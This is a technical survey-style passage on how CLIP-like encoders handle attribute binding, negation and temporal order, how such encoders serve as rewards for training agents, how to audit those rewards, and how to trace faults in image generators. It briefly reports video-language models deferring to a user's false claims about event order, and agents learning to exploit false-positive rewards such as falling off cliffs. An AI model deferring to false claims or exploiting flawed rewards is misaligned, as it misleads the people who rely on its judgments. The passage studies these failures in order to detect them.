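Koishigarina and colleagues used probes to show that CLIP's text embeddings record which colour belongs to which object. On image embeddings of computer-generated scenes, such as a red cube beside a blue sphere, their probes were right 96% of the time, compared with 66% for an image encoder trained to recognise colours without linking them to objects. But CLIP itself chose the right caption over one with the colours swapped only 50% to 58% of the time, depending on the dataset.

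A simple model shows how both results can be true. Let the unit vector *u* stand for everything the two scenes have in common. The text encoder marks the pairing by moving a small distance *ε* along a direction *w*, forwards for one pairing and backwards for the other. The image encoder does the same along a direction *w′*. Both directions are at right angles to *u*:

$$t_{\pm}=\sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\,u\pm\varepsilon w,\qquad i_{\pm}=\sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\,u\pm\varepsilon w'$$

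A text probe can measure along *w* and an image probe along *w′*, so both succeed. The similarity score depends on how well the two directions agree, because the right caption beats the swapped one by

$$2\varepsilon^2\,(w\cdot w')$$

If the directions are the same and *ε* is 0.1, the right caption scores 1.00 and the wrong one 0.98. If the directions are at right angles, both captions score 0.99. If they are opposite, the wrong caption scores higher.

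Measurements on CLIP fit this picture. Koishigarina and colleagues compared the weights of text and image probes and found cosine similarities of 0.09 to 0.20. They then kept both encoders frozen and trained a single matrix to transform the text embeddings before comparing them with the image embeddings. The similarities between probe weights rose to between 0.65 and 0.78, and accuracy on new colour and object pairs rose from 58% to 95% on one dataset and from 50% to 94% on another.

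An auditor can use the matrix as a test. If the matrix makes the score work on pairs outside its training data, both embeddings contained the binding and the comparison was at fault. If the score still fails, the auditor has to probe each encoder separately. Results on real photographs were more modest, with accuracy on SugarCrepe's swapped captions rising from 62% to 74%.

### A proof that CLIP-like spaces cannot work

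Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) go further in *Is CLIP ideal?*, arguing that no amount of training would let a system represent binding if it turns each picture and each text into one vector of length 1 and compares them by cosine similarity. They conclude that if such a system can recognise which objects a picture shows, it cannot keep attributes with their objects, represent positions, or represent negation.

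The proof for binding has two steps. The first requires a picture of a cup and a plate to score higher for "cup" and "plate" than for any other object. Kang and colleagues look for the vector that does this best by maximising its similarity to the two single-object pictures minus its similarity to pictures of all the other objects. If the objects' vectors are evenly spread, this vector is the sum of the cup and plate vectors, rescaled to length 1.

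In the second step, colouring an object should move its vector only a little, since a red cup is still more like a blue cup than like a plate. The picture should also move closer to the text "red". Kang and colleagues assume that it moves exactly along the vector for that text. With *i* for pictures, *t* for texts and small constants *δ*, *p* and *q*, the picture of a red cup and a blue plate then has the direction

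$$(1-\delta)\big(i(\text{cup})+i(\text{plate})\big)+p\,t(\text{red})+q\,t(\text{blue})$$

This sum does not encode which object is red, so a picture of a blue cup and a red plate has the same sum as a picture of a red cup and a blue plate.

The algebra is right, but it assumes more than recognition requires. To recognise a cup and a plate, a model only has to score them higher than other objects, not as high as possible. The model with *u* and *w* is a counterexample. If *w* is also at right angles to the vectors for single words, moving a picture's vector along *w* multiplies all its single-word scores by the same factor, so their order stays the same. The two pictures then have different vectors, and if the texts also use *w*, each picture scores highest for its own caption.

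Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the second step relies on a strong assumption, and they show that adding random noise to the colour shift doesn't change the result. But a useful binding signal would depend systematically on which object has which colour, unlike random noise.

Their argument about negation has a similar gap. They reason that the vector for "no knife" must be the exact opposite of the vector for "knife". In that case "no knife" and "no cup" would be exactly as similar as "knife" and "cup", although they should be more similar, because most pictures satisfy both. Exact opposites are unnecessary, however. Give each object its own direction *e*, at right angles to the others, and reserve one more direction *n* for negation:

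$$t(\text{no knife})=\frac{n-e_{\text{knife}}}{\sqrt2}$$

A picture of a knife now scores −0.71 for "no knife", and a picture of any other object scores 0. "No knife" and "no cup" have a similarity of 0.5, and "knife" and "cup" have a similarity of 0. All three of the paper's conditions on negation hold for these object words, and ordinary cosine similarity ranks the pictures correctly. Alshehri and colleagues blame the way similarity adds up evidence. This is true of the frozen encoders they tested, but a text encoder that placed "no knife" here would work with the same formula.

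*The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (Lo, 2026) reaches the same conclusion about binding more generally. It restates the requirements precisely and proves that some arrangement of vectors satisfies them, so any proof of impossibility must add an assumption. For scenes with *k* objects, 2*k* dimensions can be enough, and the smaller CLIP models have 512.

The proof by Kang and colleagues approximately describes CLIP as it is. In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) found that a sum of one vector per object accounts for about 90% of the variance in CLIP's text embeddings of two-object scenes and 75% to 84% in one set of image embeddings. This is close to the first step of the proof. The second step fails because an object's vector is more than the sum of a colour part and a shape part. When Uselis and colleagues subtracted those parts from the text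 embeddings, probes could hardly recover single colours or shapes but still identified the complete objects 99% of the time.

Koishigarina and colleagues used one matrix to nearly solve binding in simple scenes, while keeping one vector per input and a similarity score. This is also direct evidence against Kang and colleagues' claim that re-projecting CLIP's embeddings cannot supply the missing properties.

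### Evidence that training is the cause

If a model fails at binding because of its training, the same kind of model should learn binding from better data. Gurung, Hoffmann and Brox (2025), in *CLIP Won't Learn Object-Attribute Binding from Natural Data and Here is Why*, tested this with small CLIP-type models and artificial pictures of one or two handwritten digits that varied in colour, size, thickness and other attributes. They labelled 100 web images to see how captions usually describe a scene, then generated some data that matched that pattern and some that did not.

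| Captions | Batch size | Embedding length | Colour binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 16 | 32 | 50% |
| Realistic | 256 | 256 | 55% |
| Ideal | 16 | 32 | 95% |
| Ideal | 256 | 256 | nearly 100% |

Binding improved when more pictures contained two objects and more captions described both. It got worse when captions mentioned only the most noticeable object or listed very few attributes. It also got worse when captions listed very many attributes, because a long list identifies the picture without any binding. Larger batches and deliberately swapped captions did not produce reliable binding on their own. With realistic captions, the largest model partly learned some attributes, such as rotation (74%, where guessing gives 50%).

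Uselis and colleagues also trained models from scratch, with separate encoders for scenes and queries and cosine similarity between them. They tested the models only on objects with attribute combinations absent from training. With 125,000 possible objects, accuracy rose from below chance to nearly perfect when the training data included 40% of the objects instead of 30%. With only 400 possible objects, the models needed about half of them in training. These models had learned a reusable rule in which attributes multiply, so "red" changes a cup's vector differently from a plate's. In CLIP, the researchers found no simple rule that predicted the vectors of unseen combinations.

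Both studies show that the architecture and the scoring formula allow binding. They use artificial scenes, though, so they can't show how much a model the size of CLIP would improve with better captions.

Lo calculated how little ordinary training rewards it. Suppose each training example has one wrong caption, and let *π* be the probability that this caption contains the same words as the right one in a different pairing. The most that binding can reduce the loss, compared with a bag of words, is about

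$$\pi\log 2$$

plus a term that is tiny when other wrong captions are easy to reject. If *π* is one in 10,000, the reduction is at most 0.00007, while pure guessing has a loss of 0.69. CLIP compares each picture with thousands of wrong captions at once, so the numbers would differ, but close rivals are rare there too. Lo also shows that a model with every pairing reversed would have only a slightly higher loss than one with every pairing right. This may be why some models score below chance on swapped captions.

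Lo finds one limit that better training might not remove. If an encoder handles nested phrases by repeatedly averaging pairs of vectors, each extra level halves the difference made by a swap at the lowest level. With 512 dimensions, the difference becomes too small to distinguish from noise beyond about two levels. Encoders that combine phrases in another way may not have this limit.

The evidence on negation is less complete. *SpaceVLM* (2025) supports *Is CLIP ideal?*, arguing that no amount of fine-tuning data can make a single vector represent negation. Against this, Sammani and colleagues looked for a direction in CLIP's text encoder that represents negation. They took 4,000 captions, had a language model write a negated version of each, and trained a linear probe to tell the original captions from the negated ones. The probe was right at least 99% of the time at the fourth layer in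 three CLIP models. This result isn't very informative alone, because the lexical baseline might be nearly as high.

Their next experiment is more convincing. When a query contained a negation, they shifted the encoder's internal states along the direction the probe had found. They ran 900 short queries, such as a supermarket scene with a shopping cart but no cashier, against 25,000 photographs. The share of top results that showed the right scene without the excluded object rose from 44.9% to 54.3%. A version of CLIP fine-tuned on millions of negated captions reached 53.1%, but scored slightly higher than the shifted encoder when smaller models judged the results.

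So a direction for negation exists, and using it can change which pictures come first. But nearly half of the first results were still wrong, and every fine-tuned model that Alshehri and colleagues tested ranked pictures for "no X" worse than chance. Researchers have trained models that handle binding in simple scenes. None of this research has produced a single-vector model that does the same for negation, although one is geometrically possible.

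### How far the number of dimensions limits a search

The length of the vectors does set a limit of another kind. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025), Weller, Boratko and colleagues ask how many dimensions *d* a search engine needs if some query must be able to return every possible set of *k* items from a collection of *n*. They require each right item to outscore each wrong one by at least 2*γ*, and prove that

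$$d\ge\frac{\log\binom{n}{k}}{\log(1+1/\gamma)}$$

Two queries that return different sets must have vectors at least 2*γ* apart, and only a limited number of points with that spacing fit on a sphere in *d* dimensions. If the vectors must be at least 0.2 apart and there are a million items, returning every possible set of two requires at least 12 dimensions. The minimum rises to 425 for sets of 100 and 3,296 for sets of 1,000.

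The number of dimensions actually needed is higher than the bound. Weller and colleagues adjusted vectors directly to fit the answers, without an encoder, and needed more than 18 dimensions to return every pair from 100 items, where the bound is 4. By extrapolation, 512 dimensions would be enough to return every pair from about 500,000 items.

They also built LIMIT, a test with questions such as "who likes apples?" and 50,000 short descriptions of people, two of which answer each question. Leading text encoders struggled to find even 20% of the right descriptions in their first 100 results. Too few dimensions cannot fully explain this failure. In a version with 46 descriptions, 12 dimensions are enough in principle, but the best encoder had far more and still found fewer than 60% of the right descriptions in its first two results. A language model that read all 46 descriptions answered every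 question correctly.

In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) separated the two explanations on 20 text collections. They kept the document vectors fixed and, for each query, computed a vector that ranked the right documents as high as possible. These vectors found at least 95% of the right documents on nearly all the collections, while real query encoders rarely found more than half, even after fine-tuning. On LIMIT, one encoder learned its training queries perfectly but found only 6.8% of the right documents for new queries.

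An auditor can adapt this method to picture search by looking for a vector that ranks pictures without knives above pictures with them. If one exists, the picture embeddings are good enough, and the query's embedding is in the wrong place. The auditor has to check the vector on pictures that weren't used to find it, because with 500 pictures and 512 dimensions, some vector will separate almost any two groups, even randomly chosen ones.

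## Testing a reward computed from an encoder before training on it

A person using a picture search can see when the encoder's score ranks the wrong photograph first. If the same score is used as a reward, an agent may spend millions of attempts learning to produce the wrong picture before anyone notices. Scoring a few hundred recordings before training catches many of these errors and takes little effort by comparison.

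### How a sentence becomes a reward

The basic reward is the cosine similarity $g\cdot s$, where $g$ is the embedding of the task description and $s$ is the embedding of the current image, both scaled to length 1.

Much of that score has nothing to do with the task, because any picture of a humanoid robot resembles the sentence "a humanoid robot kneeling" to some degree. Rocamonde and colleagues therefore added a baseline sentence that describes the scene without the goal, such as "a humanoid robot". If *b* is its embedding and *L* is the line through *b* and *g*, the corrected reward is

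$$R_\alpha(s)=1-\tfrac12\big\|\alpha\,\mathrm{proj}_L(s)+(1-\alpha)s-g\big\|^2$$

With *α* = 0 this is ordinary cosine similarity, and with *α* = 1 only the picture's position along the line counts. Most values in between worked better than either extreme.

The correction removes irrelevant variation, but it can't restore a lost word. The idea does suggest a quick test, which is to use the opposite request as the baseline. Let *g* stand for "the cup is to the left of the plate" and *b* for "the cup is to the right of the plate", and let $v_L$ and $v_R$ be pictures of the two outcomes. Then compute

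$$(v_L-v_R)\cdot(g-b)$$

This equals the margin by which the plain reward favours the right picture for the first request, plus the corresponding margin for the second. If the total isn't positive, the plain reward fails on at least one of the two requests.

### Eight poses for a simulated humanoid

In 2023, Rocamonde and colleagues used CLIP rewards to train a simulated humanoid on eight tasks, each described in one sentence. The humanoid succeeded 100% of the time at kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, raising its arms and doing the splits. It succeeded 64% of the time at putting its hands on its hips, and never at standing on one leg or crossing its arms. A single rater, one of the authors, judged the attempts and counted one as a success if the humanoid held the pose for at least half the time.

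The two scores of 0% probably have different causes. The simulated feet are round, so standing on one leg may be physically impossible, which would be a skill fault. Standing with crossed arms looks much like ordinary standing, and Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP cannot distinguish the two poses. A better encoder would therefore help with at most one of these tasks.

Success at kneeling rose from 36% with the simulator's original colours and camera to 91% with more realistic textures, and to 100% with a better camera angle as well. It was 0% with each of three smaller CLIP models. None of the five poses that reached 100% depends on negation, counting, left and right, or order in time, so these successes provide little evidence about requests that do.

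### Judging a reward without training an agent

Rocamonde and colleagues also measured *EPIC distance* (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which compares two reward functions without training an agent on either. It first removes differences that don't affect which policy is best, then measures how well the two rewards correlate. They compared CLIP's rewards with human labels that marked each state as reaching the goal or not. When both rewards depend only on the current state, the distance is

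$$D=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

where *ρ* is the correlation between them. The distance is 0 for perfect agreement, about 0.71 for unrelated rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

For kneeling, the EPIC distance fell smoothly as CLIP got larger, while the success rate jumped from 0% to 100% between the two largest models. We can therefore use EPIC distance to rank rewards, but not to tell how good a reward has to be before training works.

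EPIC distance also depends on which states people label. Suppose half the pictures show the cup on the floor, a quarter show it to the left of the plate and a quarter to the right. A reward that is high when the cup is on either side of the plate and low when it is on the floor has a correlation of 0.58 with the labels for "left", and a distance of 0.46. It looks mediocre but usable. On the left and right pictures alone, the distance would be about 0.71, the value for a reward unrelated to the request. An auditor should therefore compute EPIC distance on the states that a contrast pair has to separate.

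### A puzzle world where the reward taught nothing

In *ARM-FM*, Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) tried a CLIP reward with the baseline correction in MiniGrid, a set of puzzle worlds drawn with triangles, squares and circles. In one task, the goal sentence described an agent that had picked up both keys, opened both doors and reached the goal room. The agents made no progress on any task.

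A skill fault is unlikely, because a standard learning agent solved these puzzles with a different reward. That reward came from a *reward machine*, a small program that lists the steps in order and rewards the agent for completing each one.

Creus Castanver and colleagues blame CLIP's weak spatial reasoning and the abstract drawings, but the wording of their goal and baseline sentences may also be a cause. The goal sentence describes steps the agent has already taken, which a single picture may not show. In the baseline sentence, the agent has not picked up any key and has not opened any door, so if the encoder largely ignores "not", the baseline may be very close to the goal. Scoring a few dozen labelled pictures before training would have helped to tell these explanations apart.

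### Rewards for the wrong order

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, studied rewards that compare an agent's behaviour with a written instruction. They trained the encoders on expert play from three games: Montezuma's Revenge, Crafter and a MiniGrid navigation task. They then took matching recordings and instructions and spoiled the match in one of four ways:

- playing the recording backwards
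- adding "do not" to the instruction
- joining two recordings and their two instructions, then swapping the order on one side only
- joining them in the same way, then cutting one part off one side

The spoiled pairs still scored high, even though the recording no longer fulfilled the instruction. One of the paper's examples is the instruction "turn off the machinery, then perform maintenance". A score that depends only on whether both actions occur could be just as high for a robot that reaches into the running machine before switching it off.

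Rewards of this kind made the agents worse at the games. The table shows scores for agents that received the game's own rare reward plus the extra reward in the first column. The novelty bonus rewards an agent for reaching unfamiliar situations and does not use language.

| Extra reward | Montezuma | MiniGrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Novelty bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
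| Encoder, current frame | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Encoder, changes over time | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| Novelty bonus and encoder, current frame | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |

In all three games, adding an encoder reward alone was worse than adding nothing. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents received reward for falling off cliffs.

A *false positive reward* is given for behaviour that does not fulfil the request, and a *false negative* is a reward withheld from behaviour that does. Huang and colleagues found that false positives did more damage when they compared two artificial rewards built from exact knowledge of the game. One omitted the reward for some correct sub-goals. The other rewarded every sub-goal but also gave a small one-off reward of 0.1 in some wrong places.

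This is probably because an agent that misses a reward keeps searching, while an agent that gets a false one learns to return to the wrong place. Huang and colleagues support this with a proof that treats the reward as an estimate of future success. In the proof, overestimates, but not underestimates, weaken the guarantee on how good the learned policy will be.

They acknowledge that their very difficult games may exaggerate the effect. The agents could also earn the game's own reward for reaching the goal. If the encoder is the only source of reward and it misses every success, the agent has nothing to learn from.

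False positives matter most early in training, when successes are rare. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) checks reward models in advance on about 10,000 labelled robot recordings for each of four groups of tasks. It reports *precision*, the share of rewarded attempts that really succeeded, and *recall*, the share of successful attempts that got a reward. If the robot succeeds in a share *p* of attempts, and the reward model accepts a share *r* of successes and *f* of failures, then

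$$\text{precision}=\frac{rp}{rp+f(1-p)}$$

| Robot's success rate | Failures accepted | Precision, if *r* is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 95% |
| 2% | 5% | 27% |
| 2% | 1% | 65% |

A reward model that looks excellent on a balanced test can therefore pay mostly for failures at the start of training.

### Why averaging frames loses the direction of time

A common way to embed a recording is to embed each frame separately and average the results. For frames $x_1,\dots,x_T$ and an image encoder *f*, the recording's embedding is

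$$\bar v=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}f(x_t)$$

Playing the recording backwards puts frame $x_{T+1-t}$ in position *t*. The sum has the same terms in a different order, so $\bar v$ and its cosine similarity with any sentence stay the same, however good the text encoder is.

The same proof covers any other formula that ignores the frames' positions, such as the highest score or the sum of per-frame rewards. Many training methods discount later rewards, which can break the tie, but only by favouring recordings whose high-scoring frames come early, which is not what "before" or "after" means.

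Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) confirmed this on two vision encoders in *RESUME*. Reversing a clip changed the averaged score by 0.0000. When they weighted the frames by their position in time, reversal changed the top answer for 75% to 86% of clips, so the separate frame embeddings contained information about order. The text embeddings were also a problem, because answers that differed only in the order of events had cosine similarities of 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.58 to 0.72 for answers with different content.

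Averaging over frames can preserve some information about order. If the robot moves the cup before lifting the plate, some frames show the cup in its new place and the plate still on the table. Those frames never occur if it lifts the plate first. The averages for the two orders can therefore differ, but the reward still has to match that difference to the word "before". Averaging loses order most clearly when two behaviours are near reversals of each other, such as opening and closing a drawer.

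One remedy is to score the change between frames. *Provable Ordering and Continuity in Vision-Language Pretraining for Generalizable Embodied Agents* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called DecisionNCE, which subtracts an earlier frame's embedding from a later one's and takes the cosine similarity between the result and the sentence's embedding. Reversing the recording flips the score's sign, so the score can distinguish opening from closing. But if it compares only the first and last frames, it cannot show which of two steps came first when both orders end in the same scene.

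Another remedy is an encoder that processes the whole clip at once. In *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling*, Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers on frozen video encoders to name the action in a clip, then played the clips backwards. They scored each encoder by the share of changed answers that became the opposite action, such as "pulling" instead of "pushing", multiplied by how far the embedding had moved. The V-JEPA encoders, which learn by predicting missing parts of a video in embedding space, scored nine times as high as VideoPrism, whose training includes matching videos to text. VideoPrism's classifier changed its answer most often, but the new answer was least often the opposite action.

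This is awkward when building a reward, because an encoder trained to match videos with text is the natural choice for comparing a recording with a sentence. V-JEPA learns from video alone, so it would need an extra trained component to make that comparison.

### Whether video-language models do better

A video-language model takes a recording and a question together and produces a text answer. A builder can ask whether the robot succeeded and use the answer as a reward. The answer can depend on the order of the frames, so the proof about averages doesn't apply.

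Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026), in *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, looked for where a video-language model loses the direction of time. They trained linear probes at six stages of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to tell whether a clip was playing forwards or backwards, where guessing gives 50%. Probe accuracy was 73.1% at the vision encoder and 67.9% at layer 9 of the language model, but only 51.4% at layer 18 and 53.0% at layer 26. If the loss is real, it is a use fault, because the encoder passes on the direction and the later layers don't keep it for the answer.

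The pattern was different for camera motion. A probe for zooming and panning scored 39.3% at the vision encoder and between 32% and 37% at later stages, compared with 25% for guessing. Sethuraman and colleagues conclude that the encoder never represents camera motion properly. That could matter for a robot with a wrist camera, since a reward model has to distinguish a moving camera from a moving object.

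Both results come from one model. The probes in the language model also used only the last visual token, so other tokens might still encode the direction of time. The score for camera motion is clearly above guessing, and a weak linear probe can't show that the rest of the information is missing.

The paper's behavioural tests cover 12 models, all now at least a year old. Gemini 2.5 Pro detected 91.3% of spatial changes, such as an inserted object, but only 30.6% of temporal ones, such as shuffled frames. It rejected 81.4% of a self-described expert's false claims about the order of events, while ten other models rejected between 26% and 44%. The test contained no true claims, so it can't distinguish deference to the user from a general tendency to agree. Either would cause a reward model to give false positives when asked whether the robot has finished.

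Some newer models do describe a reversed recording correctly. In *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?*, Rahman (2026) played clips backwards to several of them, and Qwen3-VL described the reversed event. Molmo2 did too, as long as the position numbers attached to the frames matched the new order. When those numbers kept the original order, Molmo2 described the forward event, which it had never been shown. An auditor should therefore reverse the video file itself and load it in the usual way, so that the position numbers match the reversed order.

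A preference for the usual direction remains. In six of the seven models Rahman tested, 59% to 75% of the wrong answers about reversed clips described the forward event, compared with about 37% expected if the errors were random.

### Robot reward models in 2026

Current models still make errors that matter for contrast pairs. In one recording from *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a robot dropped a product into the wrong basket, so the true progress on the task fell back to zero. The estimates from Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna kept rising, and the one from Opus 5.5 reached full progress. Among several specialised reward models, only VLAC-Cut gave a final estimate near zero.

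VLAC-Cut failed on a different recording, in which a robot needs several attempts to put flowers in a vase. Its estimate rose during every failed attempt, while the estimates from two versions of a model called Robo-Dopamine fell back each time. Single examples like these don't give error rates, but they show why one kind of test is not enough.

*RoboReward* (2026) reports similar mistakes by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model that Google DeepMind designed for robotics. The model gave full marks to a robot that was still holding a toy monkey above a towel, and two out of five to one that had opened a drawer.

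Better training may help. *Robometer* (2026) presents a reward model trained partly on comparisons between recordings. In the paper's examples of robots smoothly carrying out the wrong task, the model's progress estimates stay low throughout.

The wording of the goal can also cause errors. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) keeps the recording fixed and rewords the goal. When the rewording switched between describing the action and describing its result, some general-purpose models scored the same recording as both a failure and a success for more than half of the test set.

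### Scoring the pairs before training

For each contrast pair, the auditor needs recordings of both behaviours. A person can make them by steering the robot, or a script can make them in a simulator. Both recordings should start from the same scene, and they should be made and scored with the same camera, frame rate, prompt and scoring formula that training will use.

Before scoring anything, someone should watch the recordings from the reward model's camera and say which request each one fulfils. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* describes a case where a robot puts a bottle opener in a drawer while its wrist camera shows only the drawer's front. If a person can't tell from the recording whether the robot succeeded, the builder should move the camera before blaming the encoder.

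Next, the auditor scores one recording forwards and backwards against several different sentences. If the two scores are identical for each sentence, the formula probably ignores the order of the frames, which the auditor can confirm by reading the code. If it does, no wording will make it reward one direction over the other.

The main test uses requests *a* and *b* with recordings *A* and *B* of the correct behaviours. With *S* for the score, a pair passes only if

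$$S(a,A)>S(a,B)\quad\text{and}\quad S(b,B)>S(b,A)$$

This test is Winoground's image score with recordings in place of pictures. Random scores pass a pair 25% of the time, and a reward that ignores the difference between the requests never passes. If a pair fails, probes on the embeddings can help tell an encoding fault from a readout fault.

The auditor should also compare the margins with the variation in score among correct recordings that differ in speed, lighting or arm position. If raising the elbow changes the score more than moving the cup to the other side does, the agent will probably learn to raise its elbow.

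To measure false positives, the auditor needs a cut-off above which an attempt counts as a success. Huang and colleagues set theirs from the scores of recordings known to be correct. For example, a cut-off at the tenth percentile of those scores accepts about 90% of correct behaviour. They also gave the reward only once per instruction. In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) similarly counted an attempt as successful only if a video-language model's probability of answering "yes" exceeded an adjustable threshold. They first had to fine-tune the model on labelled attempts by their own robot, because the original wasn't accurate enough.

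The auditor then scores recordings that deserve no reward. These should include the other behaviour in the pair, the right steps in the wrong order, a task abandoned halfway, a robot that doesn't move and a blank video. If they score as high as the correct recordings, no cut-off will separate the two groups.

No study has established how good these results must be. The thresholds below are reasonable starting points for a robot whose mistakes are easy to undo, except for the one in the last row, which is for prohibitions.

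| Check | Pass threshold |
|---|---|
| Both comparisons correct | 90% of 200 pairs for each distinction |
| Same decision after rewording the request | 95% of recordings |
| Correct recordings accepted | 90%, on recordings not used to set the cut-off |
| Wrong recordings accepted | at most 1% of 1,000 |
| Forbidden behaviour accepted | none of 300 recordings |

With 200 independent pairs, a result of 90% means the true rate is probably above 86%. Accepting none of 300 forbidden recordings puts the 95% upper limit on the acceptance rate at about 1%. The 1% limit on wrong recordings comes from the precision table, where about a third of early rewards still go to failures at that rate.

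A prepared test set can't include every odd behaviour an agent might discover, such as falling off a cliff. With a simulator, the auditor can run several thousand attempts with random actions and watch the 50 that score highest. The agent will learn from attempts like these early in training, so if few of them look like progress on the request, the reward isn't ready to use.

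## Finding the faulty part in an image generator

An image generator learns how to use the text embedding, so a faithful embedding doesn't guarantee the right picture. If someone asks for a room without a cat and gets a cat, the encoder may have lost "without", or the generator may have drawn the cat even though the embedding preserved the word. Researchers can help separate these cases by changing the encoder's output while keeping the generator the same, and by tracing the word through the generator's layers.

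### What the generator receives

Early Stable Diffusion models, such as versions 1.4 and 1.5, use only a CLIP text encoder. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1 combine CLIP with T5. *ORCA* (Hemmat, Sanian and colleagues, 2026) explains that these models add T5 because its training on language preserves structure that CLIP's contrastive training discards. Several newer generators have dropped CLIP. Sana uses the language model Gemma 2, FLUX.2 klein uses Qwen3, and Qwen-Image uses Qwen2.5-VL, which can also process images.

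All of these generators receive token states, and some also receive a pooled vector. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) describes how FLUX.1 handles both. T5's token states form a *text stream* of 512 positions, while a separate *image stream* has one position for each patch of the unfinished picture. In the network's first 19 blocks, the two streams have separate weights and exchange information only through attention. The next 38 blocks process them together. The pooled CLIP vector and the current noise level together set numbers that rescale and shift the signals inside each block.

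### How often generators draw what the prompt forbids

Elfatairy and colleagues published the most detailed test of negated prompts, NegT2IBench, in October 2026. Its 4,800 prompts cover colour, material and four kinds of relation between objects, and each contains up to two positive and two negated statements. Eleven generator configurations drew four pictures per prompt. Software detected the objects and checked each statement separately. Its results matched the majority judgment of human annotators slightly more closely than a single annotator's did.

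Nine of the eleven configurations did worse on one negated statement than on one positive statement. The table gives the percentage of correct pictures for six of them.

| Generator | One positive statement | One negated statement |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | 76.3 | 42.6 |
| FLUX.2-klein-9B | 72.8 | 29.0 |
| Qwen-Image | 67.5 | 35.2 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 55.2 | 54.8 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 36.1 | 44.1 |
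| Stable Diffusion 1.5 with NegationCLIP | 35.7 | 44.3 |

The two Stable Diffusion 1.5 rows are the exceptions, but their higher scores on negation don't show that the model handles negation well, because a weak generator that seldom draws a requested attribute will often leave out a prohibited one by accident.

Accuracy fell most for colour, from an average of 85.0% for prompts like "a red cup" to 31.3% for prompts like "a non-red cup". These generators can draw cups in other colours, so a skill fault can't explain the drop. Over all the prompts, 41.5% of the failed statements were negated ones where the picture showed what the prompt had excluded.

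The colour figures also show that "non-" had some effect. Once the software finds the cup, it classifies it as either red or not red. If the generators had ignored "non-", they would have drawn red cups about as often as before, and accuracy on the negated prompts would have been at most about 15%. The actual accuracy was twice that, so at least some of the generators received the prefix and responded to it, though not nearly enough.

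The scores for relations are harder to interpret. Negated statements about depth scored slightly higher than positive ones (44.0% against 41.7%), but 55.5% of the passes for negated statements came from pictures where the software couldn't determine which object was in front.

### Replacing the encoder

Elfatairy and colleagues also replaced the text encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.5 with NegationCLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on negated captions. Overall accuracy rose from 14.5% to 14.9%, which is within the margin of error of about 0.7 points. This result doesn't rule out a fault in the original encoder, because the test was too weak.

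One problem, which the paper acknowledges, is that the two runs used different guidance scales, 9.0 and 7.5. At each step, the generator makes one prediction with the prompt, $v_{\text{prompt}}$, and one without it, $v_{\text{none}}$. It then exaggerates the difference by a factor *s*, the guidance scale:

$$v=v_{\text{none}}+s\,(v_{\text{prompt}}-v_{\text{none}})$$

A different *s* changes how strongly the whole prompt affects the picture, and that change could hide a small gain from the new encoder or be mistaken for one.

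The more serious problem is that nobody retrained the generator, whose attention layers learned to use the original CLIP's token states. If NegationCLIP marks "not" by moving a vector in some new direction, the generator was never trained to respond to that direction. Fine-tuning may also have improved the pooled vector more than the token states, which are what Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses. NegationCLIP was also a doubtful replacement, since it ranked pictures correctly for "no X" only 19% of the time in the search test by Alshehri and colleagues.

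If accuracy jumps as soon as someone swaps the encoder, the old encoder was very likely at fault. If nothing changes, the result could mean almost anything. A fairer test has three steps:

1. Confirm with a probe that the new encoder's token states separate the contrast pairs.
2. Train two copies of the generator for equally long on the same captioned pictures, one with each encoder.
3. Compare them on new pairs, with the same guidance scale and number of steps.

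If only the copy with the new encoder improves, the old encoder was limiting the system. If both copies improve equally, the extra training caused the improvement.

### Changing the embedding slightly

A gentler method keeps the encoder and edits its output. *TIE* (Hong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) used it to study objects and attributes that go missing from pictures made by CLIP-based generators. CLIP's token vectors all point partly in one common direction. Rotating the vectors for the requested objects and attributes towards that direction raised the share that went missing from 27.3% to 35.7%. Rotating them away lowered it to 22.3%, while random rotations of the same size made almost no difference.

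The generator was the same throughout, so the geometry of CLIP's output affects what appears in the picture. The rotation uses only the embedding and a fixed direction, so it can't add information about the request. Any object that reappeared must already have been in the embedding. By the definitions used here, the omission of those objects is a use fault, even though editing the encoder's output reduces it.

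### Following a word from text to picture

Mazur and colleagues traced how words are processed in FLUX.1 schnell, a fast version of FLUX.1 that makes a picture in four steps. They trained *transcoders*, networks that each approximate one layer of the generator using a large set of *features*, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features correspond to something recognisable, such as cats or the word "left". Because transcoders make the connections between features explicit, the researchers could calculate how much each earlier feature contributed to a later one, including contributions from the text stream to the image stream. They then strengthened or suppressed chosen features during generation and examined the resulting pictures.

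For the prompt "a room without a cat", the researchers found a text-stream feature that was active on "without" and also on "empty". Other text features for emptiness fed into it. Yet the cat was missing from only 7 of 80 pictures for prompts of this kind. Strengthening all the emptiness features raised the number to 10, which could easily be chance. When the researchers instead suppressed the text features for the cat, the cat disappeared from all 80 pictures.

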